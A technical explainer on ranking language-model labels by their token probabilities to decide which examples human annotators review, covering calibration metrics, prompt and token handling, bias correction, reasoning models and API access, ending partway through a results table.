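# Using language model label probabilities to choose which examples humans should judge

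## What the method does and the ideas it rests on

Confidence-based review divides a labelling job between a language model and people. For example, a research team might have 10,000 online comments to sort into hateful and not hateful. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can label them all at little cost. Human judgement costs far more, and the team can pay for only 1,000 comments to be judged this way. The model first labels every comment and produces a confidence score for each label. The team then sends the 1,000 comments with the lowest scores to people. Where a person disagrees with the model, the person's label goes into the dataset.

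The *labelling model* is the language model that labels the comments, the *human budget* is the 1,000 human judgements, and the *selection score* is the number used to order the comments. The score can come from the *label probability*, the probability the labelling model gives the label, read from its distribution over the next word or words. It can also come from a *stated confidence*, a figure the model writes when asked how sure it is, or an *agreement score*, the share of repeated answers, reworded prompts or different models that give the same label.

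The rule is useful only if wrong labels are concentrated at the low end of the ranking. Suppose the labelling model gets 8,500 of the 10,000 comments right. If the team picks 1,000 comments at random, people will find about 150 of the 1,500 errors, and correcting them will raise accuracy from 85% to 86.5%. Sorting by score does no better than this if the scores are unrelated to correctness. But if half of the 1,000 lowest-scored comments have wrong labels, people fix 500 errors and accuracy reaches 90%. The remaining 1,000 errors are confident errors, meaning wrong labels with scores too high to be selected for review.

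How well the assumption holds depends on the model and the task. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports stated probabilities from three current models on 3,575 news sentences, each also judged by five people. Among sentences that a model labelled factual, a higher probability generally went with a larger share of human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but there was no comparable trend for those labelled "mixed".

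*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a much worse case. On an empathy task, the model gave 78% of items a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 38.3% of those labels were correct, close to the task's base rate of 37.1%. Even if people had reviewed all the remaining items without error, about 48% of the dataset's labels would still have been wrong. On most of the study's tasks, though, confidence helped rank labels by how likely they were to be correct.

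Models also differ in how they use the confidence scale. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compares several models on a qualitative coding task. For Claude Opus, agreement was 54 points higher on high-confidence labels than on low-confidence ones. GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a team reviewing labels under 0.9 would have had to review all of them. Gemini Flash put over 91% of its labels at 0.7 or higher, and below 0.9 its confidence carried almost no information.

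### From uncertain classifiers to uncertain labellers

The rule is older than language models. Lewis and Gale (1994) named it uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to train a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories, for very rare topics. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the topic and people can label 500, a random sample will usually contain no examples of the topic for the classifier to learn from.

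The method works in a loop. The current classifier scores every unlabelled text, and the algorithm picks the few texts the classifier is least certain about. With two categories, these are the texts with a probability nearest 0.5. A person labels them, and the algorithm then trains a new classifier on all the labels so far. The loop repeats for as long as the person is willing to continue.

Lewis and Gale tried this on 319,463 newswire headlines and ten topics. Each run began with three headlines known to belong to the topic and added four per round, up to 999. In some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same effectiveness. This well-known figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage. For six of the ten topics, the classifier trained on 999 chosen headlines beat the one trained on all 319,463, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their training method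 made poor use of large samples. On one topic no strategy worked well. They also identified the idea's weak point, which is that when nobody has labelled the data, the classifier's own output has to be used to guess which examples it is getting wrong.

With more than two categories there are several ways to say "least certain". Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes two. Least confidence looks only at the top label and picks the example for which that label has the lowest probability. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

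$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of label $i$. A comment with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and a comment with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 tie on least confidence, since the top label has 0.5 in both. Their entropies, with logarithms to base 2, are 1 and 1.5, so entropy sends the second comment to a person first. With two labels both measures give the same order. Settles illustrates the gain with a small test on sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, where 30 chosen labels gave an accuracy of 81% and 30 random ones 73%.

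All this work used the uncertainty of the classifier being trained. *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead used the uncertainty of the model that supplied the labels. GPT-3 labelled texts using a prompt with two to eight worked examples. On short movie-review sentences, a label cost as little as 0.2 cents, compared with 11 cents on a crowdsourcing platform. People then relabelled the texts for which GPT-3's score for its answer was lowest, and a smaller model was trained on the resulting mix of human and GPT-3 labels. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, the smaller model reached 80% accuracy this way, compared with 77% when people and GPT-3 labelled separate, randomly chosen questions on the same budget.

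That three-point gain is the fairest measure of what the selection rule contributed. The study's better-known result, a saving of 50% to 96%, comes from comparing GPT-3 labels, with or without added human labels, to human labels alone. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) credits the whole saving to confidence-based review, which it calls the dominant way of combining people and language models. Wang and colleagues also simulated the human labeller by looking up the label already in the dataset.

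Later labelling models work without labelled examples. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, and Wang and Li gave their models only a description of the task and the text. A team can therefore have a label and a score for all 10,000 comments before any person has judged one. This avoids the early rounds in which Lewis and Gale's classifier, which had only three headlines to learn from, sometimes searched in the wrong place. *From Selection to Generation*, a survey of active learning with language models by Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), describes the model's "dual role" as predictor and selector.

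One drawback of this change is that the labelling model usually doesn't learn from people's answers. In the 1994 loop, the classifier that chose the examples did, so its errors in one round might be corrected in a later one. If a labelling model mistakes a certain kind of sarcasm for praise, with a probability of 0.99, it will keep doing so however many judgements people supply. If the team then trains its own classifier, examples that are hard for the labelling model may be easy for the classifier, and vice versa.

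### Three purposes and three rules

Sending people the lowest-scored tenth of examples is a sensible default, but whether it is the right rule depends on what the labels are for. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024), most of whose authors work for the labelling company Toloka, distinguishes active learning, which aims to produce the best model, from hybrid labelling, in which a model labels the simple items and people label the complex ones. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) adds a third purpose, statistical estimation.

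Suppose the team wants a *student classifier*, a smaller model that learns from the labels and will sort next year's comments by itself. This is the usual setting for *active learning*, in which a model trains in rounds and an algorithm chooses which examples people label next. A human judgement is useful here if it improves the student. When 200 near-copies of one ambiguous joke sit at the bottom of the ranking, the student gains little from labels after the first few. Lewis and Gale had already addressed this problem by taking half of each batch from above 0.5 and half from below, so that exact duplicates could not normally fill it. Settles describes a related problem, a text that lies on the border between two categories and resembles nothing else in the collection. Its score is very low, but the student learns almost nothing about other texts from its label. When choosing examples to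 train the student, its uncertainty matters at least as much as the labelling model's.

A team that wants an accurate dataset has to correct every wrong label among the 200 jokes, even if the corrections would teach a model nothing new. It therefore makes sense to rank examples by the chance that their labels are wrong, and the team then has to decide how far down the ranking to review. *ACT as Human* (2025) fixes the human budget in advance, has a second model estimate the probability that each label is wrong, and samples examples for review according to that estimate. Candès and colleagues instead have the team choose the share of errors it can accept, say 5%, and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. People label a small random sample, which the procedure uses to calculate a cutoff, and then label everything on the uncertain side of that cutoff. The cutoff determines how many examples people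 have to label. Bad uncertainty scores increase that number, but the error limit still holds at the chosen level of risk.

When the goal is instead to estimate a quantity, such as the share of comments that are hateful, more accurate labels can give a worse estimate, because errors can cancel. If 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are hateful, a labelling model that misses 400 of them and wrongly flags 400 others is 92% accurate and gives the correct share of 10%. A model that misses none and wrongly flags 300 is 97% accurate but gives an estimate of 13%.

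Reviewing only the 1,000 comments with the lowest scores reveals nothing about errors among the other 9,000. Lewis and Gale faced the same problem when they asked how a person could know that the classifier was good enough to stop, and they noted that estimating from a non-random sample would need new methods. Zrnic and Candès (2024) provide such a method in *Active Statistical Inference*. Each comment gets a known chance of human review, larger where the model is less certain, and each correction is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so a correction to a comment that had a 1 in 20 chance of review counts 20 times. The estimate is then right on average, however poor the labelling model is. The uncertainty scores affect only its precision, but *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores make the estimates very noisy.

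### Scoring the confidence itself

All of these rules need a definition of the correct label, and nearly all work in this field uses the human label. This assumes that each comment has one correct label and that anyone the team asked would give it. "Accuracy" then means agreement with the human label, and "error" means disagreement with it. People do disagree, often about the comments on which models are uncertain, but the convention makes it possible to quantify confidence.

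*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model labels 200 comments with 80% confidence in each label, and 160 of those labels are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 130 are right, it is overconfident.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes this in one number. It groups labels with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the labels. For example, suppose 60 labels have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of them (80%) are right, a gap of 0.10. Another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 26 of them (65%) are right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On the empathy task, the very confident group alone would make the ECE at least 0.40.

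The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, if three right labels have confidences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right label has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every right label has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

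A model can be well calibrated but rank comments badly, or the reverse. If it gives every comment a confidence of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is useless for choosing what to review. Halving all the confidences of a model that ranks well makes it badly calibrated but doesn't change which 1,000 comments have the lowest confidence. The literature does not always distinguish the two properties. When Gligorić and colleagues call their models' stated confidence calibrated, they mean that higher scores went with higher accuracy, which is a claim about ranking.

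Good ranking is enough for a team that has a fixed human budget and reviews the least confident labels first. A team that accepts every label above 0.9 because it expects nine in ten of them to be right also needs good calibration. Calibration is easier to fix than ranking. *Recalibration* uses examples labelled by people to fit a function that adjusts the model's scores to better match how often its labels are right. On the empathy task, it could map a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.4. But a function that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the comments in the same order, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

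## Reading a label probability from a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Normally the software uses these probabilities to pick one token, then discards them. To get a label probability, a team keeps the probabilities at the position where the label belongs.

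The prompt has to make the position of the label predictable. It describes the task, gives the comment, lists the permitted answers and stops where the answer should begin: "Is this comment hateful? Answer Yes or No." *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) builds prompts this way for rating scales, ending each one just before the number. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the ratings, whereas generating a short explanation would take another 50 to 100 tokens per item.

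The prompt also needs the context a person would need. Katz asked four Qwen2.5 models to rate how technological a "virus" was from 1 to 9, where "virus" meant a computer virus. All four put the highest probability on 1 when given only "The virus was detected". When the sentence mentioned corrupted files and email attachments, the two largest models put the highest probability on 9. If a team shows a model comments without the posts they reply to, the probabilities will partly reflect a guess about the missing posts.

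Suppose the distribution after one comment is this:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.52 |
| yes | 0.08 |
| No | 0.28 |
| no | 0.02 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

The team adds up the spellings of each label, which gives 0.60 for Yes and 0.30 for No. It then renormalises, dividing each sum by the total for the permitted labels, 0.90. The label probabilities are 0.667 for Yes and 0.333 for No. In general, if $T_\ell$ is the set of tokens that spell label $\ell$ and $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$,

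$$P(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_\ell} p(t)}{\sum_{k} \sum_{t \in T_k} p(t)}$$

where $k$ runs over all permitted labels.

Adding up the probabilities of each label's spellings can change which label is most probable. If "Yes" has probability 0.30, "yes" 0.15, "No" 0.35 and "no" 0.02, the most probable token is "No", but the more probable label is Yes, by 0.45 to 0.37. Holtzman and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it surface form competition. Many models also have separate tokens for "Yes" with and without a leading space. Katz handles the problem through the prompt, using consistent formatting and leading spaces that match the model's usual tokens, and tries several answer formats as a check. Summing is safer where the interface shows enough tokens, but the team should count only tokens that lead to the label, since "No" can also be the start of "No idea".

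### What the discarded probability can reveal

Renormalising treats the task as a forced choice between the labels. As Katz points out, it can't change which label is most probable, because it divides every label's probability by the same number. But that number differs from comment to comment, so renormalising can change which comments look uncertain. If another comment has 0.10 on Yes, 0.05 on No and 0.85 on other tokens, its renormalised label probabilities are also 0.667 and 0.333. The two comments would tie in the ranking, even though the model would rarely have given either label for the second.

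The leftover probability is therefore worth storing with each label, and the tokens that received it are worth checking. Some of it is harmless. A quotation mark, a line break or "The" usually means that the model was about to answer in a different format, and a clearer prompt will move that probability onto the labels. If the leftover probability is on "Both", "Neither" or "Unclear", the label set may lack a category that the data need, which human review under the old labels can't fix.

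Some of the probability left over from the labels may fall on the start of a refusal, such as "I" followed by "can't". In a hate speech task, refusals may be most common on the worst comments, and a renormalised score can make such a comment look like an easy case. The team can set a limit on the leftover probability, say 0.5, and send every comment above it to a person, whatever its score. It should read a few dozen of these comments first, because a formatting fault can put thousands of ordinary comments over the limit.

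### Labels of more than one token

Longer labels need more than one reading. The probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(\text{label}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the label "counter-speech", a reply that opposes hate, is three tokens long, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, and "neutral" is one token with a probability of 0.45. The product for "counter-speech" is 0.43, so "neutral" has a slightly higher probability.

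Multiplying more token probabilities gives a smaller product, so researchers often correct for the label's length. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual correction, which takes the $n$th root of the product for a label of $n$ tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "counter-speech" it is 0.75, which is now well above the competing label's 0.45. The two figures add up to 1.20, so they are not probabilities of competing labels. Renormalising them would hide this by making them add up to 1.

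For a closed set of labels, the plain product of the token probabilities is usually the better choice, because it is the probability that the model would write exactly that label. Length normalisation makes more sense for free answers, where the same content can take five words or fifty. With labels, it favours those with predictable endings. Once the model has written "counter", for example, "-speech" is nearly certain, and its two tokens raise the average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that choices about answer tokens and length change the measured confidence even on multiple-choice questions, so a team should choose its rule before looking at the results.

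A common shortcut is to read only the probability of a label's first token. This works if each label starts with a different token and few other answers start the same way. It fails for "not hateful" and "not relevant", which share a first token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a label can still give a wrong result if one label is the beginning of another, as with "offensive" and "offensive joke". The product for "offensive" then also counts answers that continue to "offensive joke", so the team has to include the probability that the answer ends after "offensive".

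If each label has a single-letter code, one token's probability distribution covers all the labels. The prompt lists "A: hateful, B: counter-speech, C: neutral" and asks for a letter. Letter codes are also the practical choice with hosted models, which typically return probabilities only for the tokens they generate and a few alternatives at each position, not for the later tokens of a label they did not generate. The drawback is that a model can favor some letters regardless of the labels they stand for.

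### Bias towards certain labels

A model can favour one label regardless of the text. In Katz's experiments, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, rated "bug" 1 on every scale, both for the insect and for the software fault. It also rated the computer virus 1 on technology, however much context the prompt gave. Katz concludes that the model can't reliably tell the meanings apart, but a built-in bias towards answering "1" would produce the same ratings.

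Zhao and colleagues proposed the classic correction, contextual calibration, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the prompt's worked examples, appeared near the end of the prompt or were common words. Contextual calibration measures this bias by replacing the text with a content-free input such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model should give every label the same probability. It then divides each label's probability for the real text by its probability for "N/A" and renormalises.

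Suppose the model gives "N/A" a probability of 0.8 for Yes and 0.2 for No. The comment from the first example had 0.667 for Yes and 0.333 for No. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.833 and 1.667, which renormalise to 0.333 and 0.667, so the label flips to No. Despite its name, this method differs from recalibration because it needs no human labels.

The correction also changes which comments people review first. With these numbers, a comment with a 0.80 probability of Yes moves to 0.50, and one at 0.50 moves to 0.20. The first had seemed fairly safe to leave unreviewed but now goes to the front of the review queue, while the second drops back from the front. If the bias estimate is wrong, people will review the wrong comments.

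That is a real risk with "N/A", which is an odd input for a comment classifier and may have associations of its own. Later methods are mostly attempts to find a better reference point. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei et al., 2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou et al., 2023) instead uses the average label probabilities over a batch of real texts.

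The batch average is convenient for a team that has already scored 10,000 comments, but it mixes the model's bias with the true frequency of the labels. Suppose about 10% of the comments are hateful and the average probability of Yes is 0.12, so the model has hardly any bias to remove. If the team divides by the averages anyway, a comment's probability of Yes rises from 0.20 to 0.65. When a label is rare, this would add many false positives to the dataset.

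A more direct test for letter codes is to shuffle the letters. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that models favoured particular option letters regardless of content. A team with three labels can run each comment three times, so that each label has each letter once, and average the probabilities for each label. This triples the number of model runs. Zheng and colleagues need fewer runs because they estimate the bias on a small share of the items and use that estimate to correct the rest.

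### Three measures of uncertainty

Once each comment has a full set of label probabilities, the team has to reduce them to one selection score. Besides the two measures that Settles describes, least confidence and entropy, teams often use the margin, which is the gap between the top two labels. If $p_{(1)}$ is the highest label probability and $p_{(2)}$ the second highest,

$$\text{least confidence} = 1 - p_{(1)}$$

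$$\text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

A comment's label is more uncertain when its least confidence or entropy is high, or when its margin is low. With two labels, the margin is $2p_{(1)} - 1$, so all three measures rank comments by uncertainty in the same order.

With three labels they can disagree:

| Label probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
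| 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 1.54 |

The first comment is more uncertain by margin, because its top two labels have almost equal probabilities. The second is more uncertain by least confidence and entropy, because its top label has a lower probability and the remainder is spread over two other labels.

Least confidence is the natural choice for finding wrong labels because, when the probabilities are well calibrated, $1 - p_{(1)}$ is the chance that the label is wrong. Margin picks out comments whose top two labels have similar probabilities, which suits a team that cares about one boundary, such as the one between "hateful" and "offensive".

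When there are many labels, entropy can rank an example above another whose top label is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a task has 20 labels. The model gives one comment a probability of 0.70 on the top label and spreads the remaining 0.30 evenly over the other 19. It gives another comment 0.55 on one label and 0.45 on a second. The entropies are about 2.2 and 1.0 bits, so ranking by entropy sends the first comment to a person before the second. But if the probabilities are right, the top label has a 30% chance of being wrong for the first comment and a 45% chance for the second.

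None of the three measures uses the order of the labels, which is a further problem for rating scales. A rating split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 3 and 4. The first split probably means that the text has two very different readings, while a person may not care about the difference between 3 and 4. Variance, which treats the ratings as numbers, distinguishes the two splits because it is 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Katz, who used entropy, found that it tended to be higher for ambiguous items but left its value as a confidence measure to further testing.

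Software may also use a variant that isn't identified as one. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, suggests flagging a text for human review when the gap between its top two log probabilities is small. Interfaces usually report natural logarithms, so a value of −0.0214 in Dong's example means a probability of about 0.98. A gap between log probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, whereas the margin is a difference. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 have a larger margin than 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29, but a smaller ratio between the top two.

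### Labels that follow written reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. This may improve the labels, but it tends to make the label probability useless, because the reasoning becomes part of the input the model uses to predict the label. If the reasoning ends with "so the comment attacks people for their religion", the probability of "Yes" is perhaps 0.99. "No" would be just as probable if the reasoning had ended with "so the comment is mocking the attackers".

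The model may have been quite uncertain, but that uncertainty came out earlier, at the point where the reasoning turned one way or the other. By the time the label appears, the matter is settled. The number shows how well the label follows from that piece of reasoning, and gives no hint of how easily the reasoning could have gone differently. In symbols, with $x$ for the comment, $y$ for the label and $r$ for a piece of reasoning, the quantity the team wants is

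$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, r)$$

and a single run supplies only one value of $P(y \mid x, r)$.

The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, so nobody can compute it exactly. A team can estimate it by letting the model reason about the same comment several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and averaging the probabilities over $K$ runs:

$$\hat{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(y \mid x, r_k)$$

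If seven runs out of ten give Yes a probability of 0.99 and three give it 0.01, the average is 0.696, even though any one of those runs would suggest near certainty. When the individual values are this close to 0 or 1, the average is almost the same as the share of runs that chose Yes. The team can then count final answers instead of using token probabilities, which gives an agreement score.

Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one and measure the probability only coarsely. If 90% of all possible runs on a comment would end in Yes, ten sampled runs will still all end in Yes 35% of the time, and the comment will then look the same as one where every possible run gives Yes. In a collection of 10,000 comments, thousands may tie for the top score. This hardly matters to a team that reviews only the lowest-scoring tenth, as long as the doubtful comments show some disagreement. The team can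 save money by starting with three runs and adding more only where they differ, but it will then never recheck comments where the first three agreed by luck.

Averaging also captures only uncertainty that makes the reasoning vary. A model will score 1.0 if it misreads sarcasm the same way every time, or if the prompt has already fixed the answer and the reasoning merely justifies it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom Katz cites on this point, found that written explanations can be plausible without reflecting what led to the answer.

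The cheaper alternative is to turn reasoning off and read the label's probability directly, which usually gives more varied probabilities but possibly more wrong labels. Either way, the team should use the same prompt for every comment, because Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the text before an answer changes how token probabilities rank right and wrong answers.

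### Access to token probabilities in late 2026

The strongest commercial models mostly don't provide the token probabilities these steps need. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, says developers can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though fewer may come back. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they have set reasoning effort to "none".

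Of the GPT-6 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it. The guide lists classification among the common uses of "none", so reading labels without reasoning is an ordinary way to use the smaller models. A team that uses the most capable models has to rely on stated confidence or repeated runs.

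The limit of 20 tokens is rarely a problem with a few short labels. A spelling missing from the list is no more probable than the last token shown, whose probability is often below 0.001. But a long list of category codes may not fit. Some developers have also received far fewer than 20 tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported getting five alternatives per position from GPT-5.1 but server errors from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when requesting two or more. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 for another user, while its smaller version still failed.

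With only the chosen token's probability, a team would know that "Yes" had 0.52 in the first example but not the probabilities of "yes", "No" or the leftover, so it could not calculate 0.667. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format can also make the probabilities unavailable. Another user, in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, received an empty list whenever the request included a JSON schema, a template that restricts the output. All these reports concern older models, but they are a good reason to test a handful of comments before designing a project around the score.

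OpenAI also lets developers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same large bias to every permitted label forces the model to choose one of them and keeps the ratios between their probabilities the same. But it also removes the probability left on other tokens, so it is better to skip the bias and renormalise the label probabilities after reading them.

Dong's 2025 guide showed developers how to get up to 20 alternative tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Google has since moved away from offering this. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models. Another developer, LossFunctionary, got a similar answer about Google's newer interface in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions"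 API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

Google Cloud's migration guide for Gemini 4 does not mention log probabilities. It rules out the lowest thinking level, "minimal", so the model would probably do some reasoning before giving a label even if the label's probability were available. Developers must also remove prefilled replies, so they can't fix the label's position by starting the model's turn with "Answer:". They can still run a prompt repeatedly, but each run needs its own request because Gemini 4 no longer returns several candidates at once. Anthropic's interface for Claude returned no token probabilities through 2025.

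A team that runs an open-weight model itself, using parameters anyone can download, faces none of these restrictions. The team can read the logits of the whole vocabulary, as Katz did with Qwen2.5, and compute the probability of any label, however long, before or after reasoning. Open-weight models are therefore the obvious choice when the label probability matters more than a few points of accuracy.

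Ready-made serving software may return less than the model computes. According to the forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running models, returns the log probability of each generated token and, on request, of the top alternatives, but not the raw logits. This is enough for label probabilities as long as every label is among those alternatives. Teams without suitable hardware can rent open-weight models from hosts such as Together and Fireworks. LangChain's integrations with both hosts have a setting for how many top token probabilities to return at each step.

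## Testing whether the probabilities separate right labels from wrong ones

A team with a probability for each of its 10,000 labels still has to check whether the wrong labels have lower probabilities than the right ones. It can't tell from calibration figures alone. Suppose two models both label 80% of comments correctly. The first gives every label a probability of 0.80, so its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5. The second gives 0.99 to every right label and 0.95 to every wrong one. Its average confidence is about 0.98, so with ten equal-width bins its ECE is about 0.18, which is poor. But its AUROC is 1, and the team could correct every error by reviewing the fifth of the labels with the lowest probabilities.

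Because ECE can mislead in this way, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) interprets ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score responds to both faults, but it can still give a better score to the less useful model. The constant model scores 0.16, while the model that ranks perfectly scores 0.18. AUROC is the first figure to look at for selection.

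Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take nearly the opposite view. They consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration and warn that active learning with miscalibrated confidence selects the wrong examples. The first point makes sense for a system that shows users its confidence. The second holds only when the model is more overconfident on some kinds of comment than on others, since uniform overconfidence doesn't change the order of the comments.

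The order of the scores is enough to guide review on a fixed budget. It is also enough to find a cutoff from human labels, as Candès and colleagues do, because the error rate then comes from people's answers and not from the scores. A team needs true probabilities to accept labels above a fixed confidence, to forecast how many errors remain by adding up the chances of error, to weigh mistakes that differ in seriousness (such as a missed threat and a wrongly flagged joke), and to merge the queues of two models. If labels at 0.9 are right 95% of the time for one model and 70% for the other, a merged queue will send people too many of the first model's labels.

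### What post-training does to label probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large pretrained models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Post-training, which uses example answers and rewards to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, made GPT-4's calibration worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and 0.074 after post-training.

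*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretrained models are well calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. If a model is 70% confident on some class of questions but right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by lowering its confidence. Training should remove miscalibration that is this easy to correct, at least where the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts answering.

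Reward-based training doesn't penalise poor calibration as pretraining does. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that it keeps adding probability to whichever answer earns slightly more reward, until that answer has almost all of it. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect because it rewards widening the gap between the two. Training on example answers should in theory preserve calibration, since it uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but it may not in practice. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that instruction tuning visibly leads to overconfidence on MMLU, whichever tuning dataset the developers used.

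Recent open-weight models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 for the pretrained versions and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the tuned versions in their normal chat format. On average, the tuning itself added 13 percentage points to ECE, and the chat format added under 3. Accuracy rose slightly at both steps.

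None of this shows that the ranking got worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides counts that help separate the two effects. It tested five pairs of pretrained and tuned models on 22,267 factual questions, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after tuning. The estimates of this increase are unstable, since a second comparison for Qwen3-8B gave a factor of 10 instead of 35, but the number rose for every model.

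Post-training made Mistral-7B's high probabilities much less reliable. Among answers with a probability above 0.95, 4% of the pretrained model's were wrong, compared with 25% of the tuned model's. A team that chose its cutoff using the pretrained model would therefore accept many more wrong labels than it expected from the tuned one. The tuned model's probabilities still partly separated right answers from wrong ones, since 58% of all its answers were wrong, far more than the 25% above 0.95.

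A team should store log probabilities at full precision because, when a model gives nearly every label a probability close to 1, the ranking may depend mostly on differences as small as that between 0.9990 and 0.9999.

### Results on classification and subjective labels

Tests on factual questions are an imperfect guide to labelling. Cook and Song (2026) point out in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that uncertainty in classification comes more from ambiguous texts than from missing knowledge. They tested eleven open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, without written reasoning, on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Scoring methods based on token probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, well above the methods that used only the model's written output. Replacing the labels with single-token codes kept the ranking about as good but lowered accuracy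 by 3 to 6 points on average.

Cook and Song also tried Jev, a commercial classifier that its maker trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. It was generally better calibrated than the best open-weight models, but its accuracy and AUROC were comparable to theirs, so training for calibration evidently did little to improve its ability to find errors.

In the example of 10,000 comments with 1,500 wrong labels, suppose that the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.75, reviewing the 1,000 lowest-scored comments would then find about 440 errors, compared with 150 for a random 1,000. It would find about 300 at an AUROC of 0.65 and about 615 at 0.85. Typical label probabilities are therefore well worth using, but reviewing only 1,000 comments would still miss most of the errors.

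AUROCs differ widely between tasks, which averages don't show. Xie and colleagues renormalised the label probabilities of five models on four classification tasks and found AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.86. Three of the tasks test reading comprehension or common sense. The fourth, AG News, involves labelling news items by topic. It is the closest of the four to ordinary labelling work, and four of the five models had their lowest AUROC on it.

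| Model on AG News | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 85.6% | 0.750 | 0.132 |
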